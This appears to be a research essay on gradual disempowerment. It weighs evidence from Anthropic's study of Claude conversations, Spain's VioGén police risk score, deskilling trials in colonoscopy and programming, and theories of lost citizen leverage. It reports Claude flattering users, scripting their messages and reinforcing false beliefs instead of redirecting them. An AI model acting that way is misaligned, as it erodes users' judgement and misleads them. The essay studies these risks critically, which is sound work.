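| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 of them daily. The bottom row comes closest to delegation and has the highest rate of moderate cases. A moderate grade there means that the user regularly hands over significant single decisions and keeps asking what to do. In the severe cases, some users had Claude script their messages to romantic interests word for word, including how many hours to wait before sending. Some users with a severe dependency consulted Claude before almost every action, with questions such as "should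 I shower or eat first".

The users gave up their agency without pressure from Claude. In its own summary, Anthropic attributes the problem to "people voluntarily ceding it, and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". Users rarely pushed back. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Those who came to believe false things mostly kept believing them.

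About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, against less than 1% of those about software. The gap comes partly from the definition, which doesn't count a programmer who lets Claude write all the code as disempowered unless this distorts their beliefs or values. It therefore may not show that people give up most where they compete least. For the gradual disempowerment argument, handing over the code may matter more than such distortion, because it reduces the need for human work.

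The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the subjects where the risk was highest, so a shift in subjects can't explain the whole increase. The researchers don't know the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, which would leave a larger share of these conversations among the rated ones.

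The ratings are the most worrying result. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, though this is partly because the researchers identified such cases by looking for regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average. Unlike someone embarrassed by a message they sent, someone who holds a false belief doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

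### A police force without competitors

Police forces don't compete for customers, so their use of software is a test of whether people defer to machines without market rivalry. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Its developers describe its formula as simple, so it is far cruder than a modern chatbot, but officers face the same choice of whether to overrule a machine.

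AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how police use the software. An officer fills in a form with the woman who reports the violence, the software calculates a risk level, and the officer chooses from the protective measures attached to that level. At the lowest levels, police occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may track the man's movements or guard her home. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

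Eticas (2024), which audited VioGén from the outside, cites the 2014 study for that figure, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites Eticas. Both repeat one old result, from before major reforms in 2019 and 2025. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked.

Sanz Gallardo gives several reasons for the officers' behaviour. The level acts as an anchor that pulls their later judgements towards it. Officers are busy and need to treat cases alike, and each level comes with a ready list of measures. A label such as "low risk" also looks more precise than an officer's own impression. All of these reasons would apply to any police force, even in a country with no enemies.

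But a 95% acceptance rate doesn't show that the officers gave up their judgement, because they may have agreed with the software or been right to trust it. In a 2017 study by VioGén's own team, the software scored between 0.658 and 0.8 for how well it ranked cases by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, called it one of the best available.

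The software has still failed terribly in some cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Lobna Hemid's answers to 35 questions in 2022 produced a low risk score, which the police accepted. Of 247 women killed after a police assessment, 55 (22%) had a score of negligible or low risk, according to figures that Sanz Gallardo cites. But nobody knows how many of the 55 an officer working without the software would have rated higher.

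Prosecutors and judges also rely on the score, which police send to them. In 2018 a judge refused a mother's request to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters, partly because the police had reported a low risk. Seven months later the husband killed both girls. The police had relied on a formula whose details its developers wouldn't publish.

The people who design the formula have far more influence than the officers who use it. When the designers added a murder-risk calculation in 2019, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set a new protocol for the whole system. According to Sanz Gallardo, the reform abolished the "no risk" category, required officers to record more about the context of each case and introduced personal protection plans. So the officers handed over most of their judgement, but the Spanish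 government kept control of the system and changed it when critics showed that it was failing.

### Is rivalry hiding in these cases?

Neither case is entirely free of competition. Chatbot makers compete for users, and if users prefer an assistant that flatters them and decides for them, a maker whose assistant encourages people to use their own judgement could lose business. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would like best. To test whether such a model favours disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that might lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and picked the ones that a preference model rated highest. Stricter selection made little difference to the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model did little to worsen or reduce the problem.

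This is only one way competition could shape an assistant. A maker without rivals might face the same temptation to please users if it earned more when they used its product more, but it could give less pleasing advice without losing them to a competitor.

Users compete as well. Many of the scripts that people asked Claude for were job applications or messages to people they wanted to date, and in both cases they compete with other candidates. *Who's in Charge?* also describes how this could grow, since teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. In the Spanish case, the hidden pressure is more likely to be a lack of money. The 2004 law behind VioGén also called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but the government cut these teams sharply after the 2008 financial crisis.

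Voting is closer to a case without rivalry, since one voter gains no advantage over another by being better informed. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate probably do so out of convenience or curiosity. But candidates and chatbot makers still compete for voters' attention, and the people who ask still decide how to vote.

A fair test would compare similar people using similar assistants, some from a maker that has to compete and some from a maker that doesn't. Workplaces or public services that allow only one assistant might make this comparison possible, especially if some later allow a second. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months, because the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* can't show whether someone who asks for a script today still writes their own letters next year. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, studies across many sessions, randomised trials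 and comparisons between models. These would measure the harm better, but wouldn't show much about the effect of rivalry unless they also varied how much competition the makers faced.

Testing deference among officials would be easier. Police could write down their estimate of the risk before seeing the score. These records would show how often the score changed their minds and whether it improved their predictions. It would be good evidence for the argument from convenience if officers who had no competitors and enough time still adopted scores that were worse than their own estimates. There would be much less to worry about if they dropped their estimates only when the score was better.

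### Is delegation a loss at all?

Many critics would say that the evidence so far shows people getting help without losing control. Sharma and colleagues say that deference and fading skills are not always disempowering. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may lose the ability to steer by the stars but still reaches their destination.

One critic of the gradual disempowerment argument says it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI could be less so. If control means getting the results people want, handing over decisions could give them more control. The critic also notes that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from capable AI. If AI does what its owners want, the critic sees the serious danger as a few people ending up with most of the power.

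The sceptic who debated the cost of human control also argues that, before adopting a new way of running a company or a government, people can ask AI what it would lead to. If the answer is that everyone would lose power, they will choose something else. They need not coordinate or be especially public-spirited, because leaders and shareholders want to keep their own power and will want whatever runs their organisation to be honest with them. Even people without a personal AI representative could ask an ordinary assistant. The sceptic accepts that many people may be deluded or refuse to listen, but expects some to keep power.

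Another participant replied that competition would leave people no time to think about the advice. Without rivalry, though, a single developer or a group of states with a reliable treaty could take a month to think. The advice argument is therefore stronger in those two cases than in the competitive world for which the sceptic defended it.

A different reply would apply even without competition. One commenter proposed a half-serious "law of conservation of wisdom", which holds that an AI designed to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. People often want conflicting things. Someone may want to be healthy in twenty years but also to avoid upsetting their family, questioning their religion or thinking hard today. When a choice has one good and one bad consequence, an AI can change what the person prefers by making one of them more vivid. An AI that respects someone's wish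 not to think about the future is still doing what they want, even if they end up miserable.

The commenter also considered building AI that gives more weight to what people would want after reflection, but saw further difficulties. Developers would have to decide which preferences count as wise, so the wisdom would come from them. People who are not yet wise would decide whether to use such an AI, and they might prefer a more agreeable one. The AI would also change people's minds by design, which makes it harder to say that they are in control. The commenter left the question open, and a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" admitted in reply that the value judgements of existing AI systems sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

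The advice also has to reach someone who can use it. The same author jokingly imagined a well-behaved government assistant that warns an official about gradual disempowerment and says that only a massive reform of the state would help. It then explains that it can't advise on destabilising the government, and offers tips on mental health instead. The joke illustrates how an AI that obeys an institution may not be free to help people change it. The author also doubts that leaders act as freely as the sceptic assumes, since they often end up serving the organisations they run.

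The Claude conversations offer some support for the reply about wisdom. People did ask for advice, often with questions such as "am I wrong?", and in the troubling cases they got an answer that suited them and rated it highly. But these cases are a small minority of the conversations, and a more capable assistant might be better at giving unwelcome answers. The evidence mainly shows that asking for advice is not enough, because the adviser also has to be willing to contradict the person, and the person has to keep consulting an adviser who does.

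The critic who favoured handing over to aligned AI also tried to build the best case against doing so, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, people come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. They treat warnings as attacks on their status and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Companies then stop selling assistants that tell the truth on awkward subjects. Market competition causes much of this, but people would still want to think well of themselves without it, and a monopolist might also prefer an assistant that never embarrassed the company.

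### When delegation becomes a loss of control

The two sides partly disagree about what control means. The critic thinks people have control if things turn out as they want. The other side defines control as the power to set and reset goals, so people must also be able to change course. A contented population might have control in the first sense but not the second, and it would not notice the difference until it wanted something else.

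| Case | Can people tell if it goes wrong? | Can they take the decision back? | Who sets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using satellite navigation | Yes, on arrival | Yes, with a map and some effort | The driver |
| Spanish officer using a risk score | Often only after another attack | The officer can raise the level, and the ministry can change the formula | The law and the ministry |
| User asking whether a partner is "toxic" | Sometimes, through regret | Yes, unless they feel unable to cope alone | The user, until they adopt the assistant's verdict |
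| People in Forster's story | Yes, but they get used to it | No | In effect, the needs of the Machine |

People who delegate a decision lose control of it when they can't tell that the arrangement is failing them, or can tell but can't take the decision back. Having even one of these abilities offers some protection. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still look for another surgeon, and people who see that a system is getting worse have a reason to preserve an alternative while they still can. Both abilities can fade after people delegate, as they forget how to do the work themselves.

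Handing over goals is more dangerous than handing over tasks, because people judge a delegate by whether it achieves what they want. If the delegate also shapes what they want, they will probably be satisfied whatever it does. Winner's reverse adaptation matters most in this case, and the advice argument is weakest, because the advice would come from the same source as the goals.

The number of people who delegate to the same system also matters. If one driver follows bad directions, other drivers can point out the mistake, but if the police, the prosecutor and the judge all start from the same system's score, few people are left to form an independent view of the case. An officer who doubts the score can still increase it, but the psychologist and the social worker who might have confirmed the doubt may no longer be there to ask.

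## Would people lose the ability to understand and take back control?

Comprehension loss occurs when people's skills and understanding decline until they can no longer check or take back what they delegated. It happens when skills fade from disuse or when systems become too fast, large or complex for anyone to follow. Neither process depends on competition, so both could affect people who delegate purely for convenience.

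### The person kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant because people are slow and make mistakes, but they keep a person in the control room in case something goes wrong. That person spends most days watching a machine that works. When it fails, they may have lost the skills needed to handle the emergency.

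An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent several years only watching may control the plant like a beginner. They also have to take over when something has already broken and the job requires better-than-average skill.

Knowledge also fades without use. People learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that they were relying on old skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

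Supervisors also struggle to tell whether the machine is right. Nobody can watch for more than about half an hour a screen on which almost nothing happens, so a plant needs alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Engineers install the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so a person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". OpenAI's staff, who rely on AI investigators to tell them which training runs need attention, are in a similar position.

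Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even when that is less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control.

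### Doctors who got used to help

During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, doctors can now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors did without the software after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In colonoscopies without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

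The before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and adjusting for the differences may not have removed their effect. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

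The doctors also did 648 of those 1,382 examinations without the software. Experts with decades of practice probably wouldn't lose their skill in three months while doing almost half of their examinations unaided. If AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' habits than to have reduced their skill. Zhou mentions one possible change, citing an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the software was in use.

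A later Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant change from before to after in either group.

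The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their trial could have missed a small loss, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a broader review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

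### People who never learn the skill

The evidence is stronger for beginners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored lower on a quiz that everyone then took without AI. The gap was widest on finding and fixing errors. The AI group had run into a median of one error during the tasks, against three in the other group, so they had less practice at fixing them. People who supervise AI-written code especially need to be able to find and fix errors.

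The experiment lasted about an hour, and the programmers received a flat fee and had no job that depended on Trio. They might have paid more attention at work. But other researchers have found similar gaps in different tasks. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three C programming exercises. Students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs than those who used only web search, but remembered less about them. The gap was about as large after two days as immediately, which suggests that the ChatGPT users took in less rather than forgetting faster. However, an earlier study of beginners learning Python found no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

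*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes larger trials with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems, and the people who had used it did worse on those. Part of the gap in the first trial arose because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and those with AI could pass that test without knowing fractions. When the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

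| Experiment | What people did without AI | Earlier had AI help | Earlier had no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the new code package | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall of their own programs after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues, first trial | Fraction problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | Fraction problems solved | 71% | 77% |

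People may not notice what they failed to learn. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players who had AI help finished a board game with about 27 of 64 discs, against 22 for players without it. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, yet still rated their own success higher. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu used people's performance on logic puzzles with AI to predict how well they would do alone, and the predictions were too high. An employer who judged staff by their work with AI would also overestimate how well they could work without it.

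None of these short experiments followed anyone through a career, but together with the colonoscopy trials they suggest that Bainbridge was right to worry about later generations. Experts seem to keep most of what they know, at least for a while, but beginners who let AI do the work may never learn it. An organisation could then delegate for twenty years with little visible loss because its older staff could still step in. It would lose that protection when they retired.

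### A model of taking decisions back

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what fading skills do to a choice that people could otherwise reverse. Suppose people start out making every decision. Each year they delegate 10% of the decisions they still make, and take back 5% of those they have delegated. If *h* is the share that people make, next year's share is

*h* − 0.10*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*).

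The share of decisions that people make, *h*, stops changing when people hand over decisions as fast as they take them back, so 0.10*h* = 0.05(1 − *h*) and *h* = 1/3. If fading skills cut the rate of taking back from 5% to 1%, the share settles at 0.01/0.11, or about 9%.

| | 5% taken back each year | 1% taken back each year |
|---|---|---|
| Share people make after 10 years | 46% | 37% |
| After 20 years | 36% | 18% |
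| In the long run | 33% | 9% |
| Years to return to half, if people stop delegating after year 20 | 5 | 49 |

During the first decade, the share of decisions people make is much the same whether or not they lose their skills, so someone watching only that share might see no reason to worry. The difference appears if people stop delegating altogether after 20 years. Those who kept their skills are back to making half the decisions within five years, while those who lost them need 49 years, which is longer than most careers.

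The model contains no rivals, and people delegate at the same rate in both columns. It is also highly simplified. It assumes that all decisions are equally important, that the rates stay fixed and that nobody can retrain. A determined government could probably retrain people faster than the model allows, but it would need teachers who still knew the work and officials who could recognise that something had gone wrong.

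### Institutions that only AI can read

Institutions can also become too complex to understand. Suppose a tax ministry lets AI draft its rules. Human drafters have to keep rules fairly short, because clerks must apply them and taxpayers must read them. If software does the drafting, applying and reading, extra length adds almost no work, and the tax code could grow to millions of clauses that suit each case better than the old ones did. Parliament could still repeal any clause, but its members would have to ask an AI what the repeal would do. Spain's government could reform its police risk score partly because the score came from a 35-question form that people could still understand.

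*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government might lose its understanding without meaning to. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect larger problems that develop slowly. Sahoo expects this to get worse when AI systems select information for how well it holds attention. In this scenario, officials hurry from one emergency to the next, begin to see human deliberation as a delay, and delegate more to AI. Analysts who worked on prevention move to crisis teams or leave. Eventually nobody in the government can contest the AI's recommendations or revise the values its designers gave it decades earlier. Elections continue, and representatives approve what the AI systems propose.

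Sahoo turns part of this into an equation for human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change AI decisions:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*).

Here *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, *δ* is the yearly loss from delegating (8%), and *α* is the loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused (9%). With these rates, institutions take 15 to 20 years to reach a point from which they can't realistically recover. Other rates that Sahoo considers plausible give between 8 and 50 years.

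However, nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, so the decline is an assumption, not a finding. The dates are rough estimates of how long capacity would last if nobody rebuilt it. Sahoo also reports that capacity would recover under a full package of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and mandatory human deliberation on major choices. That may be true, but the printed equation can't produce a recovery.

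Sahoo's real-world evidence is US federal spending. By Sahoo's classification, annual spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its old level after the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal budget is trillions of dollars. The trend is consistent with the idea that crises crowd out prevention. But most of this period came before governments had capable AI, and a smaller budget doesn't prove that officials understood less.

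Sahoo's equations include no rival firms or states. But Sahoo does expect people who profit from outrage to produce more of it, and this competition for attention could happen in a country with no foreign enemies. A company that controlled every news feed could choose to reduce the outrage, although it might earn more by doing nothing.

In Sahoo's simulations, procedures that let people object to AI decisions only delayed the loss, from about 18 years to 25. They might also help hide it, because people would see that an official register had recorded their complaints but might not notice that AI systems were reviewing and almost always rejecting them.

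### Can people keep their skills alive?

Airlines have faced Bainbridge's problem for decades. Autopilots do most of the flying on a long trip, but pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle failures. In 2013, after noticing more errors in manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand when conditions allow. Pilots can practise safely in good weather, and crashes attract public attention, which gives people a reason to support the expense. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and advised teaching general strategies as well as drills.

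Office work gives people fewer safe chances to practise. A ministry that made officials decide some benefit claims unaided might give those claimants slower and worse decisions. It could avoid this by having officials judge a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, which takes time but harms nobody. If the software did cause the decline in the Polish study, occasional practice may not be enough, because those doctors were working without it almost half the time. Officials would have to practise paying attention as well as making decisions.

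AI can also teach people the skills it might otherwise erode. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged 24% to 39%. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who asked for hints later solved 76% of the problems, almost the same as those who never had AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The groups of programmers were also small, with two to seven members each.

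*AI Cosmos* (2026) offers better evidence that design matters, because researchers randomly assigned 54 people to three kinds of AI help. Those who learned inside a practice scenario, with a workbench for writing and testing code, improved more than those who used an ordinary assistant built on the same model. This held for both weaker and stronger students.

But most people don't use AI this way when they have a choice. In Liu and colleagues' trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent showed its users each change and summarised what it had done, but explanations don't help people who have no reason to read them, and these users understood their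 own programs much less well than the chatbot users did. They knew this and still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

Explanations could still help with systems that are too complex to follow in full, because people can often check something they could not have produced. A citizen who can't read the tax code can ask an AI how it would affect ten families they know, then ask a second AI from a different developer. This works better for laws, which people can test on examples, than for emergency decisions. It also requires a second developer, which might not exist if a single developer were dominant.

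Some researchers doubt that there is much to fear. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence that people who rely on AI become less capable on their own as one contested study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. A large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way, and people working with AI are often more capable than people working alone. That is a good reason not to panic about the next few years, but it doesn't settle whether people could take back control, which depends on what they can do when they no longer trust the system.

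### What rivalry adds

Competition makes it harder for firms to maintain their workers' skills. Suppose each worker produces one unit an hour unaided and ten with AI, and a firm asks its staff to work without AI for one hour of an eight-hour day. Each worker then produces 71 units a day instead of 80, a loss of about 11%. A monopoly could absorb this loss, but a firm with many competitors and thin margins might not.

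As long as the firm still needs its staff, this loss can approach one eighth of output as AI improves, but never exceed it. Once AI can do the whole job alone, the firm has to pay full wages to people it keeps only so that they remember how to do it. Bainbridge's other remedy is to slow the computer down to a speed people can follow. The loss from doing this has no such limit, because it grows as AI gets faster.

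A regulator can take most of this pressure off firms by binding them all to the same rules, as aviation authorities do with airlines. Among states, only an agreement could have the same effect. In the model, rivalry that doubled the yearly rate of delegation from 10% to 20% would reduce the human share from a third to a fifth if people kept their skills, and from 9% to under 5% if they didn't. Removing rivalry might instead halve the rate to 5%. People whose skills had faded would then keep 17%, which is still only half of what they would keep by delegating at 10% and preserving their skills.

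Without rivals, an organisation could afford to preserve its skills, but someone would still have to insist on it every year. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. A finance department will also find it hardest to see why the operators of these systems need training.

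## Would rulers who no longer need people still serve them?

Workers who forget how to do a job also lose the power to refuse to do it. That power is part of their leverage, the influence people have because institutions need their labour, taxes, service or consent. Rulers and employers may treat people well out of decency or respect for the law, but they also do it because they would suffer if people stopped working, paying or obeying. AI could remove this last reason.

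The leverage argument holds even if rulers don't become cruel. A finance minister who must choose between a university and a data centre may pick the one that brings in more money. For most of history, ordinary people had little say in such choices. Democracy arose and survived under unusual conditions, as *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) points out, and those conditions may not last.

### What states need people for

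Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. On this view, governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later.

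They expect AI to weaken rulers' dependence on their people through taxes, the security forces and the law. Most governments raise much of their money from people's work, so they gain when people are healthy, educated and productive. They also rely on most taxpayers to pay without being forced. If AI companies produced most of the taxable income, a government could neglect its people's skills without going broke, and a tax strike by ordinary citizens would hardly hurt it.

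Security forces restrain a government because they consist of people. Any officer can refuse an order, and if rulers harm the population too badly, their soldiers may stand aside during an uprising or join it. Autonomous weapons would not refuse unless someone had designed them to, and automated surveillance could let rulers stop a protest before it started. David Duvenaud said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if someone announces on the radio today that they are the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. With a robot army, he said, only the few people with administrator access might know who was in charge.

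Legal systems depend on people too. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a judge can read a harsh rule narrowly. If AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, whoever sets up the AI decides how much of this leniency remains. Citizens would also find it harder to defend their rights under laws they could not read without AI.

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes a similar argument about war. It notes that the voters of ancient Athens were also its heavy infantry, whereas a small elite could hold power where chariots decided battles, because nobody else could build them. The essay asks whether the decisive fighter of the future will be a young engineer flying a drone or an executive who owns an advanced AI model. If wars still need many skilled and brave people, those people will keep some leverage even after they lose their office jobs.

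### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to both states and companies. In their account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling. States therefore provide schools, roads and fair courts, which help people earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because their engineers could work for someone else.

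AI that can do people's jobs would weaken the first reason. Drago and Laine compare such AI to oil because it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few organisations are likely to control it, and its owners can earn money without much help from the population. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The "intelligence curse" would be the AI equivalent, in which powerful organisations invest in machines instead of people.

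A common objection is that customers will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but governments would have less reason to pay for schools. Parents without wages could not pay for schools either.

They also suggest watching how much of their revenue governments get from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies begin to provide rich countries' governments with shares similar to those from oil, the curse may have begun. This is a useful warning sign, but it would show only that a government *could* neglect its people. Norway's government doesn't, despite its oil revenue.

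### Does lost leverage depend on rivalry?

Suppose a single government ruled the world and AI did all the work. Its rulers would need citizens' labour no more than the rulers of an equally automated country with enemies. They would also have one less reason to care about citizens, since they would not need an army to fight other states. Ending rivalry between states would therefore not restore the leverage citizens lost when AI replaced their labour.

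Rivalry does make generosity riskier. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI. A ruler without rivals could pay the same basic income without fearing for the state's survival, but would still have to want to pay it.

Some of the pressure on ordinary people would come from inside the country. Duvenaud expects people who live on a basic income to become full-time activists, because they could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more. In interview excerpts published with Wiblin's summary, he imagines a country where 30% or 40% of people have time for this. He predicts that the state would collapse if it let them protest as effectively as people can today, so it would restrict their freedom. Governments now have to let people move around without constantly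 asking permission, partly because people have to get to work, and that reason would disappear.

The same situation could turn citizens against each other. When people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success usually doesn't make them poorer. If everyone depends on a fixed budget, more money for one group means less for another, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud concedes that the contest would be less bitter if people could persuade the government to increase the whole budget. A government without foreign rivals might find an increase easier to afford, since it would not need the money for an arms race.

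| Source of leverage | Effect of AI | Effect of ending rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | Weakens as AI companies provide more of the revenue | Does not restore it, though rulers may need less revenue |
| Military service | Weakens as weapons operate themselves | Weakens further, because there are fewer wars to fight |
| Refusal by soldiers, police and officials | Weakens as AI takes their posts | Little direct effect |
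| Leaving for another country | Weakens once rulers no longer miss those who leave | Disappears if one state rules everywhere; may survive under a treaty |
| Votes | Remain, but with less behind them | Little direct effect; governments lose one excuse for ignoring them |

*Interstate Competition and Political Stability* presents a simple model in which rulers have to invest in public services so that workers and capital don't go abroad. Competition between states therefore partly substitutes for democracy, and citizens are less willing to fight for democracy because they already get some of its benefits. In this model, a world government would remove the protection people get from being able to leave, even without AI. But once AI can do the work, rulers have less reason to care whether workers leave, and they would compete mainly for capital.

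### Evidence from oil states

Some governments stopped relying on taxpayers long before modern AI. Political scientists call countries that live mainly on other income, such as oil revenue, "rentier states." According to rentier-state theory, people who pay little tax make fewer demands on their government, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for other differences such as income. This was true outside the Middle East too. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil used low taxes and generous spending to reduce demands for democracy, they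 spent more on internal security, and their populations had not moved into the kinds of modern jobs that tend to encourage democracy.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. A country with weak institutions might rely on oil because it failed to develop other industries, and it might have become a dictatorship even without the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time to test whether it became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

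Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Haber and Menaldo had assumed that the relationship stayed the same for two centuries. Andersen and Ross argued that it changed in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to collect oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies, and that oil then became a serious obstacle to democracy.

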